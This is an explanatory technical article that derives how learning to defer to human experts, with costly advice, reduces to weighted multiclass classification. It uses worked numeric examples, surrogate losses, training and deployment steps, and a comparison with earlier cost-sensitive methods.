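# Learning to defer to human experts with advice: the reduction to weighted multiclass classification

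## What is being decided when a case can go to a human, with or without advice?

Learning to defer is the problem of training a system that either decides a case itself or passes it to an expert, usually a human. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out easily recognised material and human moderators screen the rest. A newer form of the problem adds advice, which is extra information the expert sees before deciding, such as a model's suggestion, a retrieved document or a test result. The system then has to choose both who decides the case and what advice the expert sees if it defers. Human time and much of this information have a cost, so the aim is a rule that minimises the sum of errors and fees.

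One way to train such a rule is to list every complete choice open to the system, treat each as a class in an ordinary classification problem, and give lower-cost choices larger weights. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it turns an unfamiliar problem into one that existing methods can handle. The reduction succeeds only if the trained rule makes the same decisions as someone who knew the average cost of every choice, so the first step is to work out what that person would decide.

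### Errors and average costs

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, a card payment or a sentence, and outputs one label from a fixed list. The simplest way to score the output against the true label $y$ is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over many cases is the error rate.

The same input can come with different true labels. Two patients may have identical readings when only one of them is ill, and no classifier can tell them apart from those readings alone. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the share of cases with input $x$ whose true label is $y$. Outputting $y$ on all those cases is wrong a fraction $1-\eta_y(x)$ of the time. This fraction is the output's conditional expected cost, meaning its average cost over all cases that share the input. The best classifier picks the label with the lowest conditional expected cost at every input.

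Deferral changes the available options but not the rule for choosing among them. The best choice for a given input is still the option with the lowest average cost at that input.

### From refusing to answer to asking someone

The oldest extra option is to give no answer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) traces its formal study to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 derived the best classifier for when every refusal carries the same penalty. Chow then worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

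Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give Chow's rule in modern notation. Let $r^*(x)$ be the conditional expected loss of the best label at $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the loss for rejecting. The classifier should answer when $r^*(x)<\varepsilon$ and reject when $r^*(x)>\varepsilon$; at a tie either will do. With two labels, 0-1 loss and a rejection loss of 0.2, it answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when that probability is below 0.2, and rejects in between. A rejection loss of one half or more would make rejection pointless, since the better of two labels is never wrong more than half the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which also uses a rejection loss of 0.2, points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability. The output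 is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A system that can identify the option with the lowest expected loss doesn't need the exact losses, and training methods for deferral rely heavily on this.

The penalty for a rejection is harder to set. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may not be measured in the same units. Shekhar and colleagues avoid the need for a penalty by letting the classifier reject up to a fixed share of cases freely, which suits an office whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of files. Franc and colleagues prove that a cap on rejections, a cap on the error rate among answered cases and a fixed penalty all lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the conditional expected loss, with some randomising at the threshold where a cap requires it. An office that cannot set a penalty but knows its capacity can therefore still use a threshold, though it must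 estimate that threshold from data.

Chow's model leaves out what happens to a case after the classifier rejects it, but usually somebody has to decide it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) include that person's loss in the objective. Their example is a model for detecting melanoma that does badly on the non-pigmented kind. With a fixed penalty for rejection, the model should pass such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, however, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also defer more often on illnesses the doctor knows well. The expected loss from deferring now varies from case to case, because the doctor's accuracy does. Madras and colleagues also prove that if the human's loss is the same constant $\alpha$ on every case, learning to defer with an added penalty of $\gamma-\alpha$ has exactly the same objective as Chow's rejection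 with a penalty of $\gamma$.

For classifiers with any number of labels, and with errors as the only cost, Mozannar and Sontag derive the best rule in one line. Let $M$ be the human's answer. The system should defer when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x)\;\le\;\Pr(M=Y\mid X=x),$$

that is, when the human is at least as likely to be right on such cases as the best label is. A fee for the human's time moves the comparison in favour of the label. Later work extended the menu to several experts with different strengths and prices, and Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, accordingly treats plain abstention as the special case of one expert with a constant cost.

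In all of this the expert takes the case as it comes. Nobody chooses what the expert will know.

### The protocol with advice

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, made that choice part of the decision. They posted the paper in March 2026 and had revised it substantially by October. The two versions use different weights and different training methods, but the set-up, the cost and the optimal policy are common to both. On each case, events run in this order:

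1. The system receives the input $x$. It has not seen any of the advice.
2. It picks an expert $j$ and an advice option $k$, where $k=0$ stands for no advice.
3. If $k$ is not 0, it acquires that one piece of advice and shows it to the chosen expert. The other pieces stay hidden.
4. The expert answers, and the answer is the final decision.
5. The system pays the expert's fee and the fee for the advice, if there was any.

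One test uses FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against written evidence. Each input is one claim. The advice options are no passages, the top passage from a text search, the top three, the top five, or the top five after a model has rewritten the claim as a better search query. With three experts, there are fifteen pairs of expert and advice. The chosen expert reads the claim with any passages the system selected and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The experts in this test are language models, not people. The derivation below is the same for both, but the difference matters a good deal in practice.

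The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the system commits to its choice before it receives the advice. It cannot recover the cost of a document that turns out to be useless, nor can it look at one document and then decide to retrieve another. It can retrieve a bundle of five passages only because the menu lists that bundle as a separate option. The value of advice in this protocol is therefore always an average over what the advice might be, given the input.

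For expert $j$ with advice option $k$, the cost of one case is

$$c_{j,k}(x,a,y)=\psi\big(e_j(x,\tilde a^{(k)}),\,y\big)+\beta_j+\gamma_k .$$

Here $a$ is the full set of advice that exists for the case, $\tilde a^{(k)}$ is the part that option $k$ reveals, and $e_j(x,\tilde a^{(k)})$ is the answer expert $j$ gives on seeing that part. The task loss $\psi$ compares the answer with the truth, and from here on it is the 0-1 loss. The expert's fee is $\beta_j$ and the advice fee is $\gamma_k$, with $\gamma_0=0$. All three terms must be in the same unit. Under the 0-1 loss that unit is one error, so a fee of 0.05 means that twenty consultations are as bad as one wrong decision. Someone has to choose this exchange rate, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

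Montreuil and colleagues count only pairs of expert and advice as actions, while Mozannar and Sontag allow each individual label and a single option to defer. These are easily combined by letting an action be either to output a given label, which incurs its task loss and no fee, or to defer to a given expert with a given piece of advice or none. With $n$ labels, $J$ experts and $K$ pieces of advice, there are $n+J(K+1)$ actions. A policy $\pi$ maps each input to one of them.

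### The best policy

A policy pays only for the action it takes. Its total expected cost is therefore $\mathbb{E}[c_{\pi(X)}(X,A,Y)]$, where capital letters stand for the random input, advice and label. One can take this average in two stages, first over all cases that share an input and then over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{\pi(X)}(X,A,Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_{\pi(X)}(X,A,Y)\mid X\big]\Big].$$

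Once the input is fixed, $\pi(x)$ is a single action, and the inner average is just that action's conditional expected cost, $\bar c_{\pi(x)}(x)$. The choice made at one input puts no restriction on the choice at another. So the way to minimise the whole is to minimise at each input separately:

$$\pi^*(x)\in\arg\min_i \bar c_i(x).$$

This is the Bayes-optimal policy. The argument requires little beyond a finite list of actions and bounded costs. It would have to change if the human could take only a hundred cases a day, because sending one case to the human would then use up a place that another case might need.

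Among the deferring actions the minimum splits into two nested ones, $\min_j\min_k \bar c_{j,k}(x)$. First find the advice that makes each expert cheapest, then compare the experts at those best-advised costs. The earlier version of the paper illustrates this with three experts, two pieces of advice and the following conditional expected costs at one input, all fees included:

| | No advice | Advice 1 | Advice 2 |
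|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Expert 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Expert 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Expert 1 does best alone, expert 2 with advice 1, and expert 3 with advice 2. Their costs are then 0.32, 0.27 and 0.24, so the case goes to expert 3 with advice 2, even though expert 3 is the worst of the three without advice. Ordinary learning to defer uses only the first column and would choose expert 1. Considering advice after making that choice doesn't help, because both pieces of advice make expert 1 worse, and the cost stays at 0.32. Finding the best choice here requires comparing the experts' costs with advice included.

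### When advice is worth buying

For a given expert the fee $\beta_j$ is the same whatever the advice, so it drops out of the comparison between advice options. What remains is the expected error and the advice fee. The best decision for expert $j$ includes some advice exactly when at least one piece $k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(e_j(X,\tilde A^{(0)}),Y)\mid X=x\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(e_j(X,\tilde A^{(k)}),Y)\mid X=x\big]>\gamma_k .$$

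This means the advice must lower that expert's expected error, on cases with this input, by more than its fee. If several pieces of advice meet this condition, the best one has the largest reduction after subtracting its fee, and it may not be the most informative. The reduction depends on both the expert and the input, so a document can be worth its fee for a junior reviewer but not for a senior one. The reduction can also be negative, because some advice misleads, and a policy that accounts for this will withhold such advice even when it is free.

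The option of advice cannot raise the optimal cost, because advice can be withheld. Every action from ordinary deferral is still available at the same cost, with $k=0$, and adding options cannot raise the minimum. This holds at each input and so also on average. Montreuil and colleagues add the condition for a strict improvement, which is that advice must lower the smallest available cost on a set of inputs with positive probability. Improving an expert therefore doesn't help if another action still has a lower cost.

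This result applies to a policy that picks the true minimum every time. A trained policy with poor estimates can acquire useless advice and do worse than if advice had never been available. The result also doesn't support showing advice on every case, because a rule that always displays the model's suggestion removes the option $k=0$, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the table above, expert 1's cost is 0.32 alone and 0.41 after reading advice 1.

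### One input, four actions

A smaller example has one input, two possible labels, one human and one piece of advice. Among cases with this input, 70% have label 1 and 30% have label 2. The human is wrong on 28% of these cases without the advice and 16% with it. Consulting the human adds 0.05 to the loss, and the advice adds 0.04.

| Action | Expected error | Fees | Conditional expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
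| Output label 1 | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |
| Output label 2 | 0.70 | none | 0.70 |
| Defer without advice | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Defer with advice | 0.16 | 0.05 + 0.04 | 0.25 |

In a thousand such cases, label 1 produces 300 errors. The unaided human makes 280 errors and charges a fee equivalent to 50 more, for a total of 330. The advised human makes 160 errors, and the two fees add the equivalent of 90 more, for a total of 250. Ordinary deferral chooses among the first three rows and outputs label 1. Deferral with advice sends the case to the advised human, which lowers the total by 0.05 per case.

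Since 30% of these cases have label 2, nobody who saw only $x$ could be wrong just 28% of the time. The human must know something that the system does not, and both Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag allow for this explicitly by giving the expert side information. A doctor, for example, can see the patient in person. In the example, this information makes the human only slightly more accurate than label 1, at 0.72 against 0.70. With no fee, the system would therefore defer even without advice, but with the fee of 0.05 it does better to predict label 1 than to defer without advice.

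The advice passes the purchase test because it cuts the human's error by 0.12 and costs 0.04. But passing the test isn't enough to send the case to the human. If the advice cost 0.10, it would still reduce the human's total cost from 0.33 to 0.31. Label 1 would have a lower cost, 0.30, so the system would output label 1 and buy no advice. The case goes to the human with advice only if the advice costs less than 0.09.

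All of this assumes that the four costs are known. In practice, someone must measure or estimate how often the human is right with and without the advice. A description of how often the human is right in each case is called a human-advice model.

### Why training cannot use the true cost directly

The obvious way to learn a policy from data would be to minimize its average loss by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This requires a loss that changes when the parameters change slightly.

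The true cost mostly has no slope for gradient descent to follow. A trained system computes a score for every action and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose that at the input above it gives label 1 a score of 2.0 and the advised human a score of 1.9. It outputs label 1, at a cost of 0.30. Raising the advised human's score to 1.95 changes neither the output nor the cost. When that score passes 2.0, the system defers to the advised human and the cost drops to 0.25. The slope is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at the jump, so it doesn't show that raising the score would eventually lower the cost. Mozannar and Sontag describe the system's loss as computationally hard to optimise and non-convex, meaning that it lacks the single-bowl shape in which every downhill path leads to the bottom.

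One way around the difficulty is to estimate each action's conditional expected cost and compare the estimates, as people have long done with Chow's rule. The other is to train the scores on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls as the scores of lower-cost actions rise relative to the rest. Each action's weight in this function depends on its cost.

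## How does the cost of deferring become a set of weights?

A policy incurs the cost of the one action it takes on each case, while a classification loss counts mismatches between the classifier's output and the right class. The reduction rewrites the policy's cost as a weighted count of mismatches. The derivation below follows the March version of Montreuil and colleagues' paper. The October version proposes a different loss and keeps this kind mainly as a comparison.

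The March version routes cases among experts that training does not change. Adding the labels to the list of actions follows Mozannar and Sontag's construction. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends their list to several experts by numbering the experts after the labels. With $n$ labels, class $n+1$ means "defer to expert 1", and so on. Pairs of expert and advice can be added the same way, because the algebra requires only a finite number of actions with one cost each.

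Each pair of expert and advice can be treated as a single action without changing which costs are achievable. Montreuil and colleagues prove that for every rule that picks the expert first and the advice second, there is a rule that picks both at once and has the same cost on every case, and vice versa.

### One record

A record is one past case in the training data. Assume for now that it holds the input, the true label and the answer each expert gave under each advice option, though in practice some of those answers are often missing. From these and the fees one can compute the cost $c_i$ of every action $i$ on that record. Let $N$ be the number of actions, pick a number $C$ at least as large as every cost, and define the weight of action $i$ as

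$$w_i=C-c_i .$$

A cheap action has a large weight and an expensive one a small weight. Now add up the weights of all the actions that the policy did not choose. There are $N-1$ of them, so the total is

$$\sum_{i\neq\pi(x)}(C-c_i)=(N-1)C-\sum_i c_i+c_{\pi(x)} .$$

The last term is the cost the policy actually pays. Moving everything else to the other side gives the identity on which the reduction rests:

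$$c_{\pi(x)}=D+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq i\},\qquad D=\sum_i c_i-(N-1)C .$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq i\}$ equals 1 if the policy did not choose action $i$ and 0 if it did. The offset $D$ contains the costs of all the actions, whichever one the policy chooses, so only the weighted sum depends on the policy. That sum is smallest when the policy chooses the action with the largest weight, because that weight then drops out.

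In the earlier example with two labels, one human and one piece of advice, the highest possible cost is 1.09, for an advised human who gets the case wrong, so $C=1.1$ is large enough. Suppose that on one record the true label is 1, and the human answers wrongly alone but correctly with the advice.

| Action | Cost on this record | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output label 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Output label 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
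| Defer without advice | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Defer with advice | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The costs sum to 2.14, so the offset is $2.14-3\times1.1=-1.16$. If the policy defers with advice, the other three weights add up to 1.25, and $-1.16+1.25=0.09$, which is the cost in the table. If it outputs label 2, the other three weights add up to 2.16, and the cost is $-1.16+2.16=1$.

The identity holds for any $C$, even zero, but the next stage, which replaces each mismatch term with a smooth loss, requires a large $C$. With $C=0$ the weights would be $-c_i$, and gradient descent could lower the loss without limit by pushing down the score of a negatively weighted action. A large enough $C$ prevents this by keeping every weight at zero or above.

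The March version sets $C$ to the largest cost on each record. On the record above, $C$ would be 1.05, and the weights would be 1.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.96. The October version's form of this loss uses one fixed bound for all records, as the example does. Both versions subtract every action's cost within a record from the same number, so the gaps between the actions' weights are the same size either way. Other reductions use other weights.

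### Averaging over what the system doesn't know

On the record above, label 1 was free and would have been the best choice. The system couldn't have known that, because when it chooses, it knows only $x$. It doesn't know the true label, the content of the advice or what the human will answer. So the next step is to fix $x$ and average the identity over everything else. Once $x$ is fixed, so is $\pi(x)$, and the mismatch terms come out of the average:

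$$\mathbb E[c_{\pi(X)}\mid X=x]=d(x)+\sum_i\bar w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq i\}.$$

Here $d(x)$ is the average offset and $\bar w_i(x)$ is the average weight of action $i$ over cases with input $x$. With a fixed $C$, the average weight is $C-\bar c_i(x)$, where $\bar c_i(x)$ is the conditional expected cost. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore picks the action with the largest average weight.

In the example, label 1 is right on 70% of the cases with this input. Its weight is 1.10 when it is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, so its average weight is 0.80. The advised human is right on 84% of these cases, with a weight of 1.01 when right and 0.01 when wrong, for an average of 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.40 for label 2 and 0.77 for the unaided human.

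The four conditional expected costs, 0.30, 0.70, 0.33 and 0.25, sum to 1.58, so the average offset is $1.58-3.30=-1.72$. Choosing the advised human leaves the other three weights in the sum:

$$-1.72+0.80+0.40+0.77=0.25 .$$

This is the advised human's conditional expected cost. Choosing label 1 gives $-1.72+0.40+0.77+0.85=0.30$, again as it should.

With the March version's choice of $C$, the average weight is the average largest cost minus $\bar c_i(x)$. Computing it requires knowing how often the human is right both with and without the advice, right only one way, or wrong both ways. If the advice never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the human is right both times on 72% of cases, right only with the advice on 12%, and wrong both times on 16%. The largest cost on a record is 1, 1.05 or 1.09 respectively, with an average of about 1.02. The average weights are then about 0.72, 0.32,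 0.69 and 0.77. Each is 0.08 lower than before, and the advised human still has the largest.

### Turning the weights into probabilities

Ordinary classification deals in probabilities of classes, which add up to 1. The average weights don't, so the next step divides each by their sum $W(x)=\sum_i\bar w_i(x)$:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\bar w_i(x)}{W(x)} .$$

| Action | Conditional expected cost | Average weight | Probability |
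|---|---|---|---|
| Output label 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Output label 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Defer without advice | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Defer with advice | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1.58 | 2.82 | 1 (before rounding) |

All the mismatch terms equal 1 except the one for the chosen action, so the policy's conditional expected cost becomes

$$d(x)+W(x)\big(1-p_{\pi(x)}(x)\big).$$

The bracket has the same form as $1-\eta_y(x)$, the error rate of an ordinary classifier that outputs label $y$ at $x$. So choosing an action at $x$ is the same problem as classifying a case that belongs to class $i$ with probability $p_i(x)$, apart from an offset and a positive scale factor that do not depend on the policy.

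If all the weights at an input are zero, they can't be divided by their sum to give probabilities. In the March version, this happens only when every action has the same cost on the records with that input. Montreuil and colleagues then assign equal probabilities to all the actions, and the policy's choice among them doesn't affect the cost.

The advised human's 0.30 is a rescaled cost that depends on the number of actions and on $C$, not the chance that the advised human is right, which is 0.84. If $C$ were 10 instead of 1.1, the advised human's probability would be 0.254 and label 1's would be 0.252. The order would be the same, but it would be harder to learn from data. A system trained this way should not display its action probabilities to users as confidence in the answer.

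The probabilities preserve the comparison between costs, because multiplying the difference between two probabilities by $W(x)$ gives the corresponding difference in cost. For the advised human and label 1, that difference is $2.82\times(0.3014-0.2837)=0.05$.

### One distribution for all inputs

So far each input has its own small classification problem, with its own scale factor $W(x)$. Training needs a single problem that covers them all. Montreuil and colleagues get one by defining a new probability distribution over pairs of an input and an action, where the action $I$ serves as the "true class". For any set of inputs $B$,

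$$\widetilde P(X\in B,\ I=i)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\bar w_i(X)\,\mathbf 1\{X\in B\}\big]}{\mathbb E[W(X)]} .$$

One can sample from this distribution in two stages. First draw an input, with a chance proportional to how common it is times its total weight $W(x)$. Then draw an action from the probabilities $p_i(x)$. The total expected cost of any policy is

$$\mathbb E[c_{\pi(X)}]=\mathbb E[D]+\mathbb E[W(X)]\;\widetilde P\big(\pi(X)\neq I\big).$$

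The last factor is an ordinary error rate, measured on the new distribution. Since the other two quantities are constants, the policy with the lowest error rate has the lowest cost. The equation holds for every policy, so the error rate still ranks policies correctly by cost when the choice is limited, for instance to policies that a small neural network can represent.

Suppose half of all cases have the input from the example and half have an easier one, on which the four actions cost 0.05, 0.95, 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The weights at the easier input are 1.05, 0.15, 1.01 and 0.98, which sum to 3.19. The easier input makes up 53% of cases in the new distribution instead of 50%, because its weights have a larger sum. The best policy sends the first input to the advised human and outputs label 1 on the second. Its average cost is $(0.25+0.05)/2=0.15$, and its error rate on the new distribution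 is about 68.4%.

Even the best policy has a high error rate, 68.4%, and no policy can get a lower one. A policy that outputs label 1 on both inputs has an error rate of 69.2%, less than a percentage point higher, but its cost is 0.175, about a sixth more than the best policy's. Accuracy on the classification problem is therefore a poor measure of a trained policy, and its actual cost on held-out records is a better one.

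To build the new distribution from data, we copy each record once for every action, use the action as the copy's class, and give the copy the weight $w_i$. The record in the first table becomes four rows with the same input, the classes "label 1", "label 2", "defer without advice" and "defer with advice", and the weights 1.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 1.01. Any classification software that accepts weighted examples can train on these rows.

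### Training and deployment

The error rate on the new distribution still jumps as the scores change, just as the true cost does, so gradient descent still cannot work on it directly. But this is now the standard problem of multiclass classification, for which there are standard smooth losses. Let $s_i(x)$ be the score that the model gives action $i$. In place of each mismatch term one can put

$$\log\sum_{i'}e^{\,s_{i'}(x)-s_i(x)} .$$

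This is close to zero when the score of action $i$ is far above the others, and large when it is far below. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives the augmented loss for one record:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\log\sum_{i'}e^{\,s_{i'}(x)-s_i(x)} .$$

This loss is the usual cross-entropy for training a classifier, except that it treats every class as partly correct, to a degree set by the weights. The March version allows a family of smooth losses, including this one. Whether minimising such a loss leads to the best decisions must be proved separately.

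The loss has a nonzero slope at points where the true cost is flat. If the scores at the example's input are 2.0 for label 1, 1.0 for label 2, 1.8 for the unaided human and 1.9 for the advised human, the system outputs label 1. The scores convert into shares, $q_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_{i'}e^{s_{i'}}$, of about 0.32, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.29. The slope of the average loss with respect to the score of action $i$ is $W(x)(q_i-p_i(x))$, which is about $+0.11$ for label 1 and $-0.02$ for the advised human. A step downhill therefore lowers the score of label 1 and raises that of the advised human, and repeated steps eventually switch the decision. The slopes all reach zero when the shares equal the probabilities in the table above, and by then the advised human has the highest score.

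Training takes these steps:

1. List the actions and set the fees, in units of one error.
2. For each record, collect the input, the true label and every expert's answer under every advice option.
3. Compute the cost of each action on that record: 1 for a wrong final answer or 0 for a right one, plus the fees.
4. Take the largest of these costs, or a fixed upper bound, and subtract each action's cost from it to get the weights.
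5. Feed the input, and nothing else, into a model that outputs one score per action.
6. Compute the augmented loss from the scores and weights, and adjust the model's parameters to lower it.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 over the data until the loss stops improving on held-out records.

In their test on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, Montreuil and colleagues ran each expert under each advice option on every training claim before training the scoring model, a small neural network. This gave fifteen answers and fifteen costs per claim. The fees for the three experts were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and the basic fees for the four kinds of retrieved evidence ranged from 0.01 to 0.03. If the second expert reads the top five passages and gets the claim wrong, the cost is $1+0.05+0.03=1.08$. With language models as experts, collecting fifteen answers takes only computing time. Collecting them from people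 is much harder, partly because people who have read the advice can't then answer as if they hadn't.

Deployment is shorter:

1. Compute the score of every action from the new input $x$.
2. Take the action with the highest score.
3. If the action is a label, output it and stop.
4. If the action is to defer with advice, acquire that one piece of advice and no other. If it is to defer without advice, acquire nothing.
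5. Pass the case to the chosen expert, with the advice if there is any, and output the expert's answer.

The deployment steps don't use the costs or weights, because the model's scores already reflect them from training, including the fees. If the price of a document doubles, the old scores no longer give the right comparison, and someone has to recompute the weights and retrain the model.

### Why single records are enough

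Training computes each record's weights from that record's true label and human answers, without computing the conditional averages used in the derivation. The advised human has a weight of 1.01 on the record in the first table and would have a weight of 0.01 on a record where they err, so no single record has a weight of 0.85.

The averaging happens inside the loss. On each record the loss is a sum of weights times smooth terms, and the smooth terms depend only on the scores, which depend only on $x$. Two records with the same input have the same smooth terms, so adding their losses just adds their weights. Over many such records the total is the number of records times the loss with average weights. Writing $\Phi_i$ for the smooth term of action $i$,

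$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(s(X))\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\bar w_i(X)\,\Phi_i(s(X))\Big].$$

In most applications no input appears twice, so the averaging relies on the model giving similar scores to similar inputs. A group of similar records then acts like repeated draws from one input. Ordinary classifiers rely on this too when they learn that an image is 70% likely to show a cat, because each training image either shows a cat or doesn't.

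The argument works only because the loss is linear in the weights. Two shortcuts look harmless and break it.

The first is to mark each record with the action that had the lowest cost and train an ordinary classifier on those marks. In the example, every record has one correct label out of two. Outputting that label has no cost, while deferring has a cost of 0.05 even when the human is correct. The lowest-cost action in hindsight is therefore always to output a label, which is label 1 on 70% of records and label 2 on 30%. A classifier trained on these marks would output label 1 every time, at a cost of 0.30, and would never defer, however good the human was.

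The second shortcut is to divide each record's weights by their sum on that record, so that every record counts equally. Keep the assumption that the advice never spoils a right answer, and suppose that the human errs equally often on both labels. With $C=1.1$, a record's weights add up to 3.26 if the human is right both with and without the advice, 2.26 if the human is right only with the advice, and 1.26 if the human is wrong both times. Because the sum is smallest when the human is wrong both times, the division increases the relative influence of those records. The averages of the divided weights are 0.32 for label 1 and 0.28 for the advised human, so the decision flips to label 1, the worse action. Any division has to come after the averaging. The algorithm doesn't need the division at all, so training can use the raw weights.

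### What the system knows when it chooses

The true label and the content of the advice go into the weights. They must not go into the scores. More generally, let $S$ be everything the system knows at the moment when it commits to an action. The right average weight is

$$\bar w_i(s)=C-\mathbb E[c_i\mid S=s],$$

and the model that produces the scores should receive $S$ as its input. In the protocol of Montreuil and colleagues $S$ is just $x$. The October version illustrates this with a bank that screens payments for fraud. The input holds the amount, the merchant and the time, and the bank can pay for the account's recent transactions or for a report on the device. Two models serve as experts, which makes six pairs of expert and advice. The bank has to compare all six before the device report arrives, so it needs each pair's average cost given the amount, merchant and time alone.

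If the model receives less than $S$, it can't distinguish some inputs that call for different actions. In the example with a hard and an easy input, a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by outputting label 1 everywhere. Its cost would be 0.175 instead of 0.15, but the estimate of that cost wouldn't be misleading.

Giving the model more than $S$ is worse, because it makes the policy look better in testing than it can be in use. Suppose the advice in the four-action example is a test that comes back positive on half the cases and negative on the other half. The conditional expected costs might then split as follows, leaving out the test's fee of 0.04:

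| Action | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Output label 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Output label 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Defer and withhold the result | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Defer and show the result | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The averages over the two columns match the earlier example. Suppose someone mistakenly includes the data table's test result column in the model's input. The model learns to output label 1 on positive cases, at a cost of 0.05, and to defer with the test on negative cases, at a cost of $0.32+0.04=0.36$. The average cost on historical records is 0.205. No system could achieve this under the protocol, because the model used the test result on positive cases without incurring the cost of the test. The true optimum is still 0.25. Including any field filled in after the decision, such as the time the reviewer took or the outcome of a later check, can cause the same problem.

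The problem changes if the system has the advice before it chooses, for example because the hospital tests everyone. Then $S$ is the pair $(x,a)$, the weights are averages given both, and the test result belongs in the model's input. The fee is paid whatever the system does, so it adds the same amount to the cost of every action and cannot affect the choice. The system uses the result to decide whether to answer or defer and, if it defers, whether to show the human the result. From the table, the best policy outputs label 1 when the test is positive and defers with the result when it is negative. Its average cost is 0.185, or 0.225 with the fee, which is below 0.25 because the system can respond to the test result. If the fee is above 0.115, however, testing everyone costs more than outputting label 1 without a test.

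The two problems nearly coincide when the advice is a suggestion that a model computes from $x$ alone. In that case $x$ determines the suggestion, so conditioning on the suggestion as well as $x$ changes none of the averages. A deferral system can use the suggestion as an input without any leak if it can compute the suggestion before it chooses and the costs include any charge for computing it.

A system could also buy the test, look at the result and only then decide who answers. The protocol of Montreuil and colleagues rules this out, but one can add it as a further action, "buy and look". This action requires a second policy, which takes $(x,a)$ as input and has its own weights. One would train the second policy first, because its average cost plus the fee is the cost of "buy and look" for the first policy. In the example that cost is 0.225, so the first policy would choose "buy and look"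 over all four original actions.

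## How do the main reductions differ?

Versions of this reduction differ mainly in which actions they list, what number they subtract the costs from, and whether the system learns its own classifier together with the deferral rule.

Turning unequal costs into weights predates learning to defer. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) considered training examples that each have their own cost of misclassification. For instance, missing a $500 fraud should count ten times as much as missing a $50 one. They showed that a classifier's expected cost is a constant times its error rate on a new distribution, in which examples are reweighted in proportion to their cost. One can therefore train on examples weighted by cost, or keep each example with probability proportional to its cost and train an ordinary classifier on the examples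 kept.

*Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning* (Zhao, Zeng, Rush and Kosorok, 2012) applies a similar idea to medicine. In a randomised trial, each patient receives one treatment and the outcome is recorded. The method trains a classifier to predict the treatment from the patient's features, weighting each patient by the outcome divided by the probability of receiving that treatment. Patients who did well get large weights, so the classifier learns to assign similar patients the treatment that worked. Choosing between a label and a human is much like choosing between two treatments, but most work on deferral assumes that each record includes the result of every action, and so provides a weight for each action instead of a single weight.

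### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag number the labels from 1 to $n$ and make deferral class $n+1$. On each record, class $i$ has a cost $c_i$, and its weight is the largest cost on that record minus its own. With $q_i(x)$ for the share that the model's scores give to class $i$, the loss on one record is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\Big(\max_k c_k-c_i\Big)\log q_i(x).$$

The costs can reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a missed tumour costs 5, a false alarm costs 1, and consulting the doctor adds 0.2. If the patient has a tumour and the doctor would miss it, the costs are 0 for outputting "tumour", 5 for "healthy" and 5.2 for deferring, so the weights are 5.2, 0.2 and 0. If the patient is healthy and the doctor would be right, the costs in the same order are 1, 0 and 0.2, so the weights are 0, 1 and 0.8. The weights add up to 5.4 for the tumour record and 1.8 for the healthy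 one, so the tumour record, where errors cost more, has three times the influence on training.

When errors are the only cost, the formula becomes much simpler. At least one label is wrong on every record, so the largest cost is always 1. The true label then has weight 1 and every other label has weight 0. Deferral has weight 1 if the human answered correctly and 0 if not. Writing $m$ for the human's answer and $q_\perp$ for the share given to deferral, the loss is

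$$-\log q_y(x)-\mathbf 1\{m=y\}\log q_\perp(x).$$

This loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the true label, plus a term that favours deferral on records where the human is right. Each option's average weight is its accuracy. In the running example without advice or fees, the weights are 0.70 for label 1, 0.30 for label 2 and 0.72 for the human. They sum to 1.72, so the shares at the minimum are 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42, and the system defers because the human's share is the largest.

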